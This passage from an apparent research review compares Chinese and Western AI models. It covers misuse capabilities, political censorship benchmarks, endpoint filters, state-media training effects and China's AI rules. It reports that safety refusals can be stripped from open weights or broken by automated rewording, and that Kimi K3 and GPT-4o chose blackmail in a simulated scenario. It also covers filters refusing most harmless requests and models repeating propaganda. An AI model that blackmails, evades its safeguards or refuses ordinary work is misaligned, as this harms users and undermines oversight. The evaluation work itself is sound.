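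CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 declined some sensitive biology questions. This is compatible with SaferAI's result, because CAISI chose questions for their sensitivity, while SaferAI set tasks with legitimate uses. GLM-5.2's refusals in biology may depend on how alarming a request sounds, as they seem to in hacking.

An independent evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 also found that the model had similar capabilities to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused far fewer weapons-related requests. A model like this is more worrying than a weak one that refuses nothing, because it can provide more useful help. The result may not hold for later Moonshot models. Kimi K2.6 refused all of the openly harmful biology requests in RefusalBench, though a filter at the hosting company may account for some of those refusals.

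Chinese researchers have looked at these risks too. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models and sorted them into zones of risk. It could not rule out that most of them were in the "yellow" zone for biology and chemistry, and said firmer claims would need more detailed study. Because most of the Chinese and Western models may fall in the same zone, the results are of little use for comparing countries. The assessment does suggest that Chinese testers share Western testers' concern about biological misuse.

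The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), adds experiments on deception, self-replication and agents that change for the worse as they build up their own memory and tools. These experiments concern loss of control more than help with weapons, so they do little to answer the question the first assessment left open.

### American and French open-weight models

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI went further than any of these testers by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a determined attacker might do with it. The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and fell short of the level that OpenAI classes as "High" capability. OpenAI also compared it with existing open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and concluded that gpt-oss might slightly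 increase the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models but did not substantially advance them.

This kind of test suits an open-weight release better than a refusal rate does, because it is based on the assumption that someone will remove the refusals. However, OpenAI was assessing its own model. The finding shows that gpt-oss added little to the danger in August 2025, but it does not show that a much stronger American model would add little now.

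The hacking results above, SaferAI's results and the Shanghai laboratory's 2025 assessment don't cover any of the three large Western releases of October 2026 (Muse Spark Open, Beam and Mistral Large 4). Mistral's high refusal rate on malicious hacking requests doesn't fill this gap, because it measures willingness to help rather than ability.

Older Western models also have weak refusals. In RefusalBench, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 did as badly as DeepSeek V3.2 on harmful biology requests. GLM and Kimi stood out in the hacking tests mainly because they were the most capable open-weight models available. An American or French model with the same abilities, and refusals that were as easy to remove, would create much the same risk.

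Mistral has also released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A company that hosts Mistral Large 4 for the public could use Shieldstral to block dangerous requests, but someone who downloads the model to plan an attack would have no reason to install the filter.

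## Surveys of political censorship

Chinese and American models had widely overlapping results in the tests of jailbreaks and harmful requests, but the two groups are much easier to tell apart on questions about Chinese politics.

### 145 questions for nine models

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, PNAS Nexus, February 2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones. Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions, each a request to describe a person, event, law or organisation. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports on China, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked individually, and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. They put each question to every model 100 times, in separate conversations.

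They counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable". They also measured how long the answers were and how many were completely inaccurate, meaning that they left out the key facts. These are the results for questions in Chinese:

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Characters per answer, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% | 337 |
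| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% | about 400 |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | about 18% | about 250 |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 8% | 447 |
| Five American models | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (three GPT models only) | about 320 to 980 |

The gap in refusals is very large, and Pan and Xu's counting method is unlikely to explain it. They identified refusals using a list of phrases, and the results matched human judgement more than 90% of the time. The list includes "I do not know", so it probably counts some admissions of ignorance as refusals. This may be why the highest American rate belongs to a version of Llama 2 called "uncensored".

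The other two measures, accuracy and answer length, differ less clearly between the countries. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely inaccurate about as often as the three GPT models, the only American models that Pan and Xu scored for accuracy. The Chinese models' answers were shorter on average even when refusals were excluded, but this difference depends heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote far more than any other model. ChatGLM and DeepSeek wrote longer answers than Llama 2.

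Inaccuracy matters most for DeepSeek. BaiChuan's figures imply that Pan and Xu did not count refusals as inaccurate answers, so the two rates can be added together. DeepSeek refused or left out the key facts in about 50% of its responses if its 22% inaccuracy rate is a share of the answers it gave, or 58% if it is a share of all its responses. Refusals alone account for 36%.

In some inaccurate answers, the models disputed the question, and in others they evaded it. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall and said the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". Other answers were false, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. A reader who doesn't already know who Liu was cannot tell that anything is missing, whereas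 a refusal at least signals a sensitive subject.

BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, then ethnic issues (such as Uyghurs and Tibetans), then protests. It seldom refused questions about Chinese leaders and policies, and the other Chinese models followed a similar pattern. But Pan and Xu asked about leaders in neutral terms ("Please tell me about Xi Jinping"), so the low refusal rate doesn't show that the models would have criticised them.

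### Three checks on the cause

Chinese models might refuse political questions because their developers made them do so, or for more innocent reasons. Pan and Xu ran three checks to narrow down the explanations.

Pan and Xu first compared responses to Chinese and English prompts. Decades of censorship have removed a lot of information from the Chinese-language internet, so a model trained on what remains might have little to say about a banned protest. If that were the whole explanation, Chinese models should answer much more freely in English. All the models refused less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Gaps in Chinese-language text therefore can't explain the whole result, though Pan and Xu accept that they may explain some of it. This comparison excludes Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese.

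The next check used 30 less sensitive questions from the same set, on subjects such as Mao Zedong, the law against domestic violence and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A model that refused because it was badly built, short of computing power or designed for customers with different tastes should refuse these too. The Chinese models refused them far less often than the more sensitive ones, and the gap with American models shrank, so technical limits and ordinary commercial choices can't fully explain the refusals either.

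This check provides little evidence about the role of training data, however. Pan and Xu confirmed that each of the 30 topics was less sensitive by searching for it on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. The topics are therefore ones that the Chinese internet covers, so a model with gaps in its training data would also do well on them. Only the comparison between languages addresses the possibility that such gaps explain the results.

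The remaining check compares models released before and after 15 August 2023, when China's rules for generative AI, which restrict political content, took effect. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before that date and refused 10% of the questions, while the three Chinese models released afterwards refused between 32% and 60%. American models changed little over the same period, which counts against a worldwide trend towards more cautious models.

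A before-and-after comparison with only one "before" model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu suggest that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness. ChatGLM also refused more than three times as often as any of the American models, so the 2023 rules can't be the only cause of the gap. China had already been censoring the internet for many years, so developers didn't need a law about AI to know which subjects were dangerous.

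Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational, covers models at only one point in time and "does not establish a causal linkage" between regulation and censorship. Together, the checks make deliberate restriction the most likely main cause, but they can't show whether developers were following the 2023 rules, older censorship rules or their own sense of caution.

### Newer models and the same questions

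Seven of the nine models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June of that year. DeepSeek is the study's only Chinese model from the period when Chinese labs began to compete with the best American ones.

Interpretic AI, a company, has since put the same questions, in Chinese, to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that another AI model judged 98 of its 113 answers to sensitive questions (87%) to be censored. This figure isn't comparable with BaiChuan's 60%, which counts only refusals and covers all 145 questions. Interpretic has an interest in a high number because it publishes a version of the same model with the censorship removed. It doesn't say which model judged the answers or whether a person checked any of the results.

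In the modified version, the judge found only 4 of the 113 answers censored. People can thus remove political censorship from downloaded weights with the same kind of tampering that removes safety refusals. Someone who wants frank answers about Tiananmen can edit the model or download a copy that somebody else has edited. However, Interpretic cautions that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct.

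People who use a Chinese model through its developer's service can't make such changes, and they may meet further layers of censorship that aren't part of a downloaded model. When Pan and Xu tested Ernie Bot by hand, certain prompts made it suggest a change of subject, and the whole conversation then disappeared from the user's history. SpeechMap, a public research project, recorded many errors when it put political questions to Alibaba's closed Qwen-Max in 2025, and attributed them to a filter on the service.

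### From refusing to repeating official positions

Early reports on DeepSeek mostly described its refusal to discuss Tiananmen or the detention of Uyghurs. By February 2026, researchers were finding that Chinese models spread narratives favourable to Beijing, according to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026).

CAISI had been measuring this since 2025. NIST announced that in CAISI's September evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" official narratives as the American reference models. The underlying rates are fairly low. Ticong reports that in one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Its rate was therefore roughly twice theirs in English and four to six times theirs in Chinese.

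Later in 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. CAISI listed Chinese Communist Party talking points for each question and measured the share that the model's answer agreed with. Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the talking points, about the same share as for DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. The share was 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic. These scores can't be compared with those from September because the questions had changed.

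CAISI calls its score a measure of censorship, but it measures agreement with official claims rather than withheld answers. A model that refused every question would presumably score close to zero. The score also depends on which claims CAISI counts as official talking points, and an agency whose mandate includes looking for foreign influence may define them broadly. The difference between 26% and 7% is harder to dismiss because both figures come from the same model and benchmark.

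CAISI has since published less on political censorship. It tested only ability and cost when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, and its July assessment of GLM-5.2 did not include a censorship test either.

### Vals AI's comparison of 25 models

The broadest recent survey comes from Vals AI, a company that runs AI benchmarks. In October 2026, Ozerov asked 25 models from six countries hundreds of open-ended questions about China in five languages. Some questions were factual, while others asked for opinions or value judgements. Each response received a score from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), with mixed answers scoring zero. A response counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, portrayed the government favourably by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sided with government authority on a question of values.

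Ozerov's list of models appears to run from most to least pro-China. It gives these positions:

| Country | Models | Position among 25 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Ten models | 1–6, 8, 9, 11, 14 |
| South Korea | Solar Pro 4 | 7 |
| United States | Eleven models | 10, 12, 13, 16, 18, 19, 21–25 |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | 15 |
| Canada | Command A Plus | 17 |
| Germany | Kolibri-1 | 20 |

When each Chinese model is paired with each American one, the Chinese model is more pro-China in 106 of 110 pairs. In the same comparison on Cisco's multi-turn jailbreak test, the Chinese model is less resistant in only 8 of 12 pairs. Developer origin therefore predicts a model's politics much better than its resistance to attack. Several of the 25 models share a developer, so the 110 pairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, but the political difference between Chinese and American models is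 still hard to attribute to chance.

Openness doesn't explain the separation either, because all of the Chinese open-weight models come before all of the Western ones. The models that clearly have public weights include five Chinese models at positions 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9, Mistral Large 4 at 15, and the American model Inkling at 19. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) also places Kolibri, from the German company Aleph Alpha, among open-weight reasoning models.

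The French, Canadian and German models fall among the American ones. Solar Pro 4 is the exception, ahead of four Chinese models, but it is weak evidence about Korean open-weight models because it is a single model and Upstage has released the weights of a different one. The positions also don't show how far apart neighbouring models are.

DeepSeek's latest model still often refused political questions, while most other recent Chinese models tended to endorse the official position instead, though not always. When asked whether China violates human rights, for example, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. Some non-Chinese models also occasionally repeated official Chinese narratives.

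A benchmark by Aleph Alpha found a similar split. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of 967 sensitive questions, compared with 92% for Mistral Small and 70% for Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies that want an alternative to foreign suppliers, so it benefits when Chinese models look bad. But its finding about DeepSeek's refusals agrees with that of Vals AI, which doesn't sell a competing model.

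Aleph Alpha also found the party line in 17% of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, an American model from Nvidia. It attributes this to training examples that Nvidia generated with DeepSeek and Qwen. Only about 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples (0.04%) are of this kind, which seems very few to have such an effect. Retraining the model without them would show whether they are the cause.

Models can also repeat Chinese official positions when users haven't asked about China. When Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, it gave a fairly balanced answer but ended by defending China's approach to the internet. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) had earlier found Chinese diplomatic phrases, such as "non-interference", in Chinese models' answers about human rights and political opposition. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's newest image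 model, inserted terms implying that Taiwan is part of China while doing routine tasks. A user who asks for a map or a translation is less likely to check for such terms than one who asks about Taiwan directly.

### How the setting changes the answers

Ozerov found that most models, American as well as Chinese, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, though the differences were much larger in the Chinese models. There was also a small difference between Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, and Traditional Chinese, used mainly in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

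One possible reason is that models infer from the language who is asking and what that person expects to hear. Ozerov tested this by adding an instruction saying the model was working inside a company in a particular country. Models generally became less pro-China when the stated country was the United States, and some gave answers more favourable to China when it was mainland China. The weights did not change, so at least part of the political slant is an adjustment to the presumed audience.

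Using the models as agents also seemed to reduce the slant. When Ozerov ran the Chinese models inside two coding-agent programs, they typically refused less and endorsed fewer official positions. Ozerov doesn't establish why. Perhaps the labs focused their political training on ordinary chat, and a coding agent's long technical instructions are too different to trigger the trained responses.

Forcing the models to answer yes or no also changed some results substantially, and the models reasoned much more often about what a tester wanted to hear. Multiple-choice surveys of political bias may therefore be a poor guide to what users see.

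An American company that tests a Chinese model as a coding agent in English would probably find little to worry about, but a student in Singapore who asks the same model about Xinjiang in Simplified Chinese would see far more of the Chinese government's official line.

### Political restraint in Western models

American models are reluctant to criticise some governments too. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked them for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit political criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it.

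DeepSeek is included in that average but probably doesn't account for the whole difference. If one of the ten models was DeepSeek's, and it refused every request about a restrictive country and none about a permissive one, it would account for only 10 of the 20 points. The Board's examples also include American models. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thai law against insulting the monarchy. The Board had sent its requests from Australia to services running mostly in the United States, where Thai law doesn't apply.

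Some models' refusals cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when the subject was Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, but the same models wrote the flyer when the subject was Donald Trump or King Charles. As the Board points out, a model's stated reason is poor evidence of why it refused, but the models did treat these leaders differently, whatever the cause.

This differs from what Pan and Xu measured. The Board asked for protest material, while Pan and Xu asked for basic facts, which the American models almost never refused to give. Some caution about protest flyers may also come from concern for the user. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, they often mentioned the danger of arrest and seldom praised the government. But an activist there who already knows the risks and wants a flyer still gets less help than one in a freer country.

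The Board draws no conclusion about the cause, which could be the training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions. Its categories also group countries that differ in many other ways. Experiments that change only the country named in a request can test the country's effect more directly.

### Language against developer origin

American models also answer political questions differently depending on the language. Research described by Fortune (2026) compared their answers to the same questions in different languages. The Chinese answers were rated more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. If language made no difference, the figure would be about 50%.

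In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) compared the effect of language with that of the developer's country. They identified 60 political issues from Chinese and American news coverage, half about each country, and built them into everyday writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the outline of a report. Two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3) each answered 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. After checking an AI judge against human ratings, Lim and Röttger used it to classify each response as positive, neutral or negative about the issue, or as a refusal.

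Subtracting the percentage of negative responses from the percentage of positive ones gives a simple measure of each model's slant:

| Model | Issues about China, in English | Issues about China, in Chinese | Issues about the US, in English | Issues about the US, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
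| Qwen-3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

In English, all four models wrote more negatively than positively about China, and the Chinese models were on average 9 points more favourable than the American ones. In Chinese, the gap was 24 points. Switching from English to Chinese made the American models 26 points more favourable on average and the Chinese models 42 points more favourable. As a result, GPT-4o-mini was more favourable to China in Chinese than DeepSeek-V3 was in English.

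On issues about the United States, by contrast, writing in Chinese made the American models more positive about the country and the Chinese models more negative, which widened the existing gap between them.

Lim and Röttger also compared the full mix of stances, using a measure that is zero when two sets of answers have the same mix. Across all 60 issues, language had a slightly larger average effect (0.066) than origin (0.056). Language mattered most for subjects such as Xi Jinping's style of government and China's handling of COVID-19. Chinese and American models differed most clearly on the treatment of Uyghurs, control over Tibet, cyber-espionage and censorship of entertainment. These differences were generally larger in Chinese.

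The estimate of the origin effect is rough because it is based on only two models from each country. The two American models, Llama and GPT-4o-mini, were 24 points apart on China when writing in Chinese, which is as large as the gap between the two countries' averages. A favourable stance is also not necessarily false, since people can honestly disagree about many of the issues, such as China's growing role in humanitarian aid.

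Counting only refusals would have missed almost all of this. The highest refusal rate in the study was 5.3%, for Qwen-3 when asked in Chinese about Chinese issues, while 39% of its responses to the same prompts took a positive view.

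## Experiments that change one thing at a time

Comparisons between models, such as Pan and Xu's, can't fully separate the effect of the developer's country from the effects of size, training data and openness. A tester can avoid this problem by using only one model. Suppose the tester sends it 100 requests about protests in Lyon, then the same 100 with "Lyon" changed to "Guangzhou", and refusals rise from 10 to 80. The model is the same in both runs, so only the name of the city can account for the difference. The experiment doesn't show why the model reacts to the name, though, and the model's training data could still be the reason.

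Vals AI similarly changed the language of its questions and the setting in which a model worked, while Liu and colleagues changed the country.

### The same request in China and elsewhere

The main part of the study covers ten models: four Chinese models, four closed American models, and two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Of the four Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 has public weights and Doubao is closed.

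Liu and colleagues wrote requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen about 18 topics, such as a new minimum wage or voter-ID rules. Half asked for help with explicitly peaceful and lawful organising of other people, for example in a strike or petition, and half asked for help writing something alone, such as an opinion piece. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Each request came in three versions, set in two Chinese cities, two cities in a foreign democracy, or two invented towns such as Riverton and Oakvale. Only the place names and the word for the government changed between versions.

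Each model received 72 requests per setting. These are the refusal rates in English:

| Model | Set in China | Set abroad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | 79 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 74 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 58 points |
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | 38 points |
| Four American models, average | 22.9% | 0.0% | 23 points |

The mean difference for the Chinese models is about 62 points, far too large to be chance. They refused 28.5% of the requests set in invented towns, close to the 24.0% they refused for foreign cities, so they were reacting to China and not to place names in general. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

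A model might refuse because organising a protest is riskier in Guangzhou than in Lyon, even if the request calls it lawful. This explanation fits the American models fairly well, because the published rates imply that these models refused about 45% of requests to organise something in China but almost none of the requests to write something alone.

It fits the Chinese models less well. They refused 86% of all requests about China, and a quarter of those requests asked only for help writing in support of a government policy, which carries little risk. Even if the models refused every other request about China, they must have refused at least 44% of these supportive ones to reach 86%.

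When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and abroad shrank from 62 points in English to about 18. The gap was 32 points if partial, heavily qualified answers counted as refusals. More evasive answers in Chinese therefore explain some of the change, but not most of it. The English figure would be a poor estimate of what a user in China encounters.

### Requests that help people organise

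Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. Liu and colleagues tested whether the models draw the same line. These are the Chinese models' average refusal rates across all three settings:

| Position on the policy | Writing alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
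| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Asking for help with organising raised refusals by 27 points on average, and opposing the government raised them by 15. The models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help one person criticise it, whereas a filter that only protected the government from criticism would refuse the criticism more often.

The average combines very different results for individual models. Organising raised refusals by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen3.8 Max and 19 for Kimi K2.6, but lowered them by 2 for DeepSeek.

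Doubao refused all but one of its 72 requests about China, so organising could hardly raise its refusal rate there. Nearly all of its 49-point effect must come from the foreign and invented settings, where the gap between organising and writing alone is more than 70 points. Doubao seems to avoid helping with political organising anywhere, whereas DeepSeek avoids Chinese politics whether or not the request involves organising.

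This experiment is less clean than the one that changed the country, because organising a strike and writing a briefing are different tasks. As a control, Liu and colleagues used harmless community events such as book drives and blood donation, where organising raised refusals by only 8 points. The extra effect for political organising was 19 points. It is statistically significant if the topics are treated as the sample (p = 0.037) but not if the four models are (p = 0.26), so it may not hold for other Chinese models.

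The models can usually tell organising and criticism apart. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95% of the solo writing requests as not organising anyone. DeepSeek still refused 35% of the requests it had labelled this way, compared with 18% for Qwen and 8% for Kimi. These figures are provisional because they match labels given in Chinese with refusals in English. Doubao refused even to classify most of the requests about organising in China.

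### How often refusals gave way

To test how well refusals hold up, Liu and colleagues used a separate set of 144 requests for help with authoritarian rule, such as rigging an election or censoring the press. Most people would want a model to refuse these. The table shows the share of each model's refusals that gave way to automated rewording:

| Model | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
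| DeepSeek | 87.5% | 57.6% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 91.1% | 73.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.6% | 84.4% | 77.1% |
| Doubao | 69.4% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 67.6% | 38.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 60.4% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | 38.0% | 34.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.3% | 31.9% | 17.6% |

The language in which refusals fail most often varies by model. DeepSeek's refusals failed more than three times as often in English as in French, while Doubao's failed least often in English. Claude was the most robust model in all three languages, but its refusals failed almost four times as often in Chinese as in English.

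In English, the Chinese models' refusals gave way more often on average, but this is weak evidence of a national difference. GPT-4o did worse than three of the four Chinese models. Randomly shuffling the country labels would produce a gap at least as large, in either direction, about one time in five. Each model's rate also covers a different set of requests, because a request counts only if that model initially refused it. Liu and colleagues describe the scoring as preliminary.

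Liu and colleagues also found that country averages depend on which models are included. On the 58 political requests in their comparison of countries, the Chinese models refused 89% on average and the American models 65%. But Gemini refused only 21% and GPT-4o 60%, and without those two the American average would also be 89%.

### Weights or endpoint

Liu and colleagues can't tell whether a restriction comes from a model's weights or from a filter at the endpoint, because they counted blocks by a hosting platform as refusals. The two small open-weight models they tested refused a combined 37% of requests about China and 22% of those about foreign countries. However, one model is American, and the combined figures don't show which model caused the gap.

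Spörer (2026) ran a more direct test in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asking 20 models routine questions about companies' annual reports, such as their revenue and cash flow. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of the questions as "high risk" when Spörer used Moonshot's own service. It answered all 20 when Spörer sent identical requests through a third-party service, which passed them to Moonshot's systems. The model and the questions were the same, so the difference must have come from how the requests were sent.

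Text in the reports seems to have set off the filter. Eight refusals concerned Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Two concerned the American fashion company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Another six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive, so the filter also makes clear mistakes.

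DeepSeek's service probably has a filter too. Three different DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, and the service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk". A shared filter is a more likely cause than three models independently learning the same five refusals.

Spörer found no refusals by GLM-4.7, Qwen3-Max or Baidu's ERNIE 5.1, but reached all three through third parties. GLM 5, reached through Z.ai's own service, refused three questions. The difference between the two GLM models could therefore be due to how they were accessed, rather than to Z.ai making the newer one more restrictive.

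These refusals were rare. Apart from Kimi's 20, Spörer recorded 18 such refusals in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models, or 0.08%. A bank using these models to analyse annual reports might never see one unless it covered Kweichow Moutai.

The filter around Kimi K3 may have much larger effects. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), produced for a small organisation called Anzen Research, compared two configurations of the model. One used Moonshot's service with its filter and the model's extended reasoning, and the other used the official weights on another company's machines with neither.

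| Measure | Moonshot's service | Another host |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Blackmail in a simulated scenario | 4% | 22% to 26% |
| Honesty under pressure (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.51 |

Most of the harmless requests that failed on Moonshot's service came back with an empty response, which suggests that a filter blocked them, not that the model refused. If so, the weights alone distinguish harmful from harmless requests fairly well. The filter may add at most about 12 points of protection against unsafe requests while blocking most harmless ones.

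The other differences are harder to explain because Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning together. Reasoning might have made the model more honest, or the filter might have blocked its worst answers. Running the official weights with reasoning switched on and no filter would help separate their effects.

The configuration can also change how Kimi ranks against other models. In the same scenario, GPT-4o chose blackmail in 13% of runs, so Kimi looks safer than GPT-4o on Moonshot's service and less safe on the other host. One person did the audit, and the refusal figures in its appendix don't match the main text, so it deserves less weight than the larger studies.

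The Oversight Board's test of political criticism offers better evidence about weights, because the Board switched off the filters offered by the cloud services it used. These are some of the individual models' refusal rates for critical flyers and poems:

| Model | Weights | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 4% | 30% |
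| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Closed | 0% | 0% |

The three open-weight models ran on Google's cloud, so a filter on DeepSeek's or Meta's own service can't explain their results. The restrictions are probably in the weights. Llama's gap is about as large as the DeepSeek models' gaps, so this kind of restraint isn't specific to Chinese models.

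The DeepSeek models stand out when asked for opinions about China. The Board asked whether various authorities were doing a good job and whether people should support them or protest against them. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers about China sided with the Chinese authorities, as did 84% of R1's 56 answers. Only 2% of R1's answers about Turkey sided with the Turkish authorities, so it doesn't simply favour whoever is in power. Anyone who downloads these models will probably get the same slant towards Beijing, though they will avoid the additional filter on DeepSeek's own service.

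### State media in the training data

A political slant in a model's weights can come from the text it learns from, even without deliberate political training. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *State media control influences large language models* by searching training data and running an experiment on Llama 2.

The researchers first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training AI models, for passages matching news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this material by excluding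 those sites.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested five closed American models for signs of the same material. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data.

For the experiment, Waight and colleagues took Meta's Llama 2 13b, an older open-weight model with little Chinese text in its training data. They gave it further training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

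- news scripted by the state
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date
- ordinary web text, with the matching state material removed

When asked in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. If the training had made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. Training on the other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less, so Chinese-language text in general can't explain the whole effect.

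After 64,000 training examples, the model trained on scripted news answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" with "China is a democratic country". The original model and the one trained on ordinary web text both answered that it was an autocracy.

This is strong evidence that state media can change a model's politics, because Waight and colleagues controlled what the model learned from. It is weaker evidence of how much state media has changed any commercial model. They gave concentrated state media to Llama 2, which had been trained on very little other Chinese text, whereas commercial models' training data probably mixes state media with much more other text. The 80% figure also measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

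The effect also appears outside China. Waight and colleagues asked American models about 37 countries, in English and in each country's main language. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. These findings are correlations, but they match what we would expect from the Llama 2 experiment.

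State media is a much less convincing explanation for the refusals that Liu and colleagues measured. Training on text that praises the government should make a model more willing to write in support of the government's policies, but the Chinese models often refused to. The effect of state media on Llama 2 was also strongest in Chinese, while the refusal gap between China and abroad was much larger in English. The refusals more likely come from later safety training or from filters.

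### Causes that no experiment has varied

None of these researchers randomly assigned regulation, computing power or lab culture. Liu and colleagues could change the country a request was about, but not the country where a lab operates. Their experiment firmly establishes that the four Chinese models treat requests about China differently. But comparing the Chinese models' 62-point gap with the American models' 23-point gap still means comparing four Chinese companies with three American ones, whose models differ in many other ways.

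Liu and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the Chinese models refuse so broadly. Developers may block more than the rules require because they are unsure where the limits are. Safety training on other harms may have made the models more likely to refuse anything that looks sensitive. The training data may also contribute. The experiments can't show how much each factor matters, and this may differ between DeepSeek and Doubao, which refuse different things although they are subject to the same national rules.

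A lab could measure the effect of its usual political training by training two copies of one model, one with it and one without, and testing both from their weights without filters. The results wouldn't show whether the lab adopted that training because the law required it, because it was cheaper than a more careful approach, or because its managers preferred to be cautious.

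## Regulation as an explanation

If national rules explain how models behave, labs should be strict about whatever their own law covers and less careful elsewhere. China mainly regulates what AI services tell the public, while the European Union regulates how developers of general-purpose models manage risk. The United States has no federal law that does either.

### What China requires of AI services

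China's main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) provides the text in English. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. The article also covers discrimination, intellectual property and personal rights such as privacy, but it doesn't mention hacking or biological weapons.

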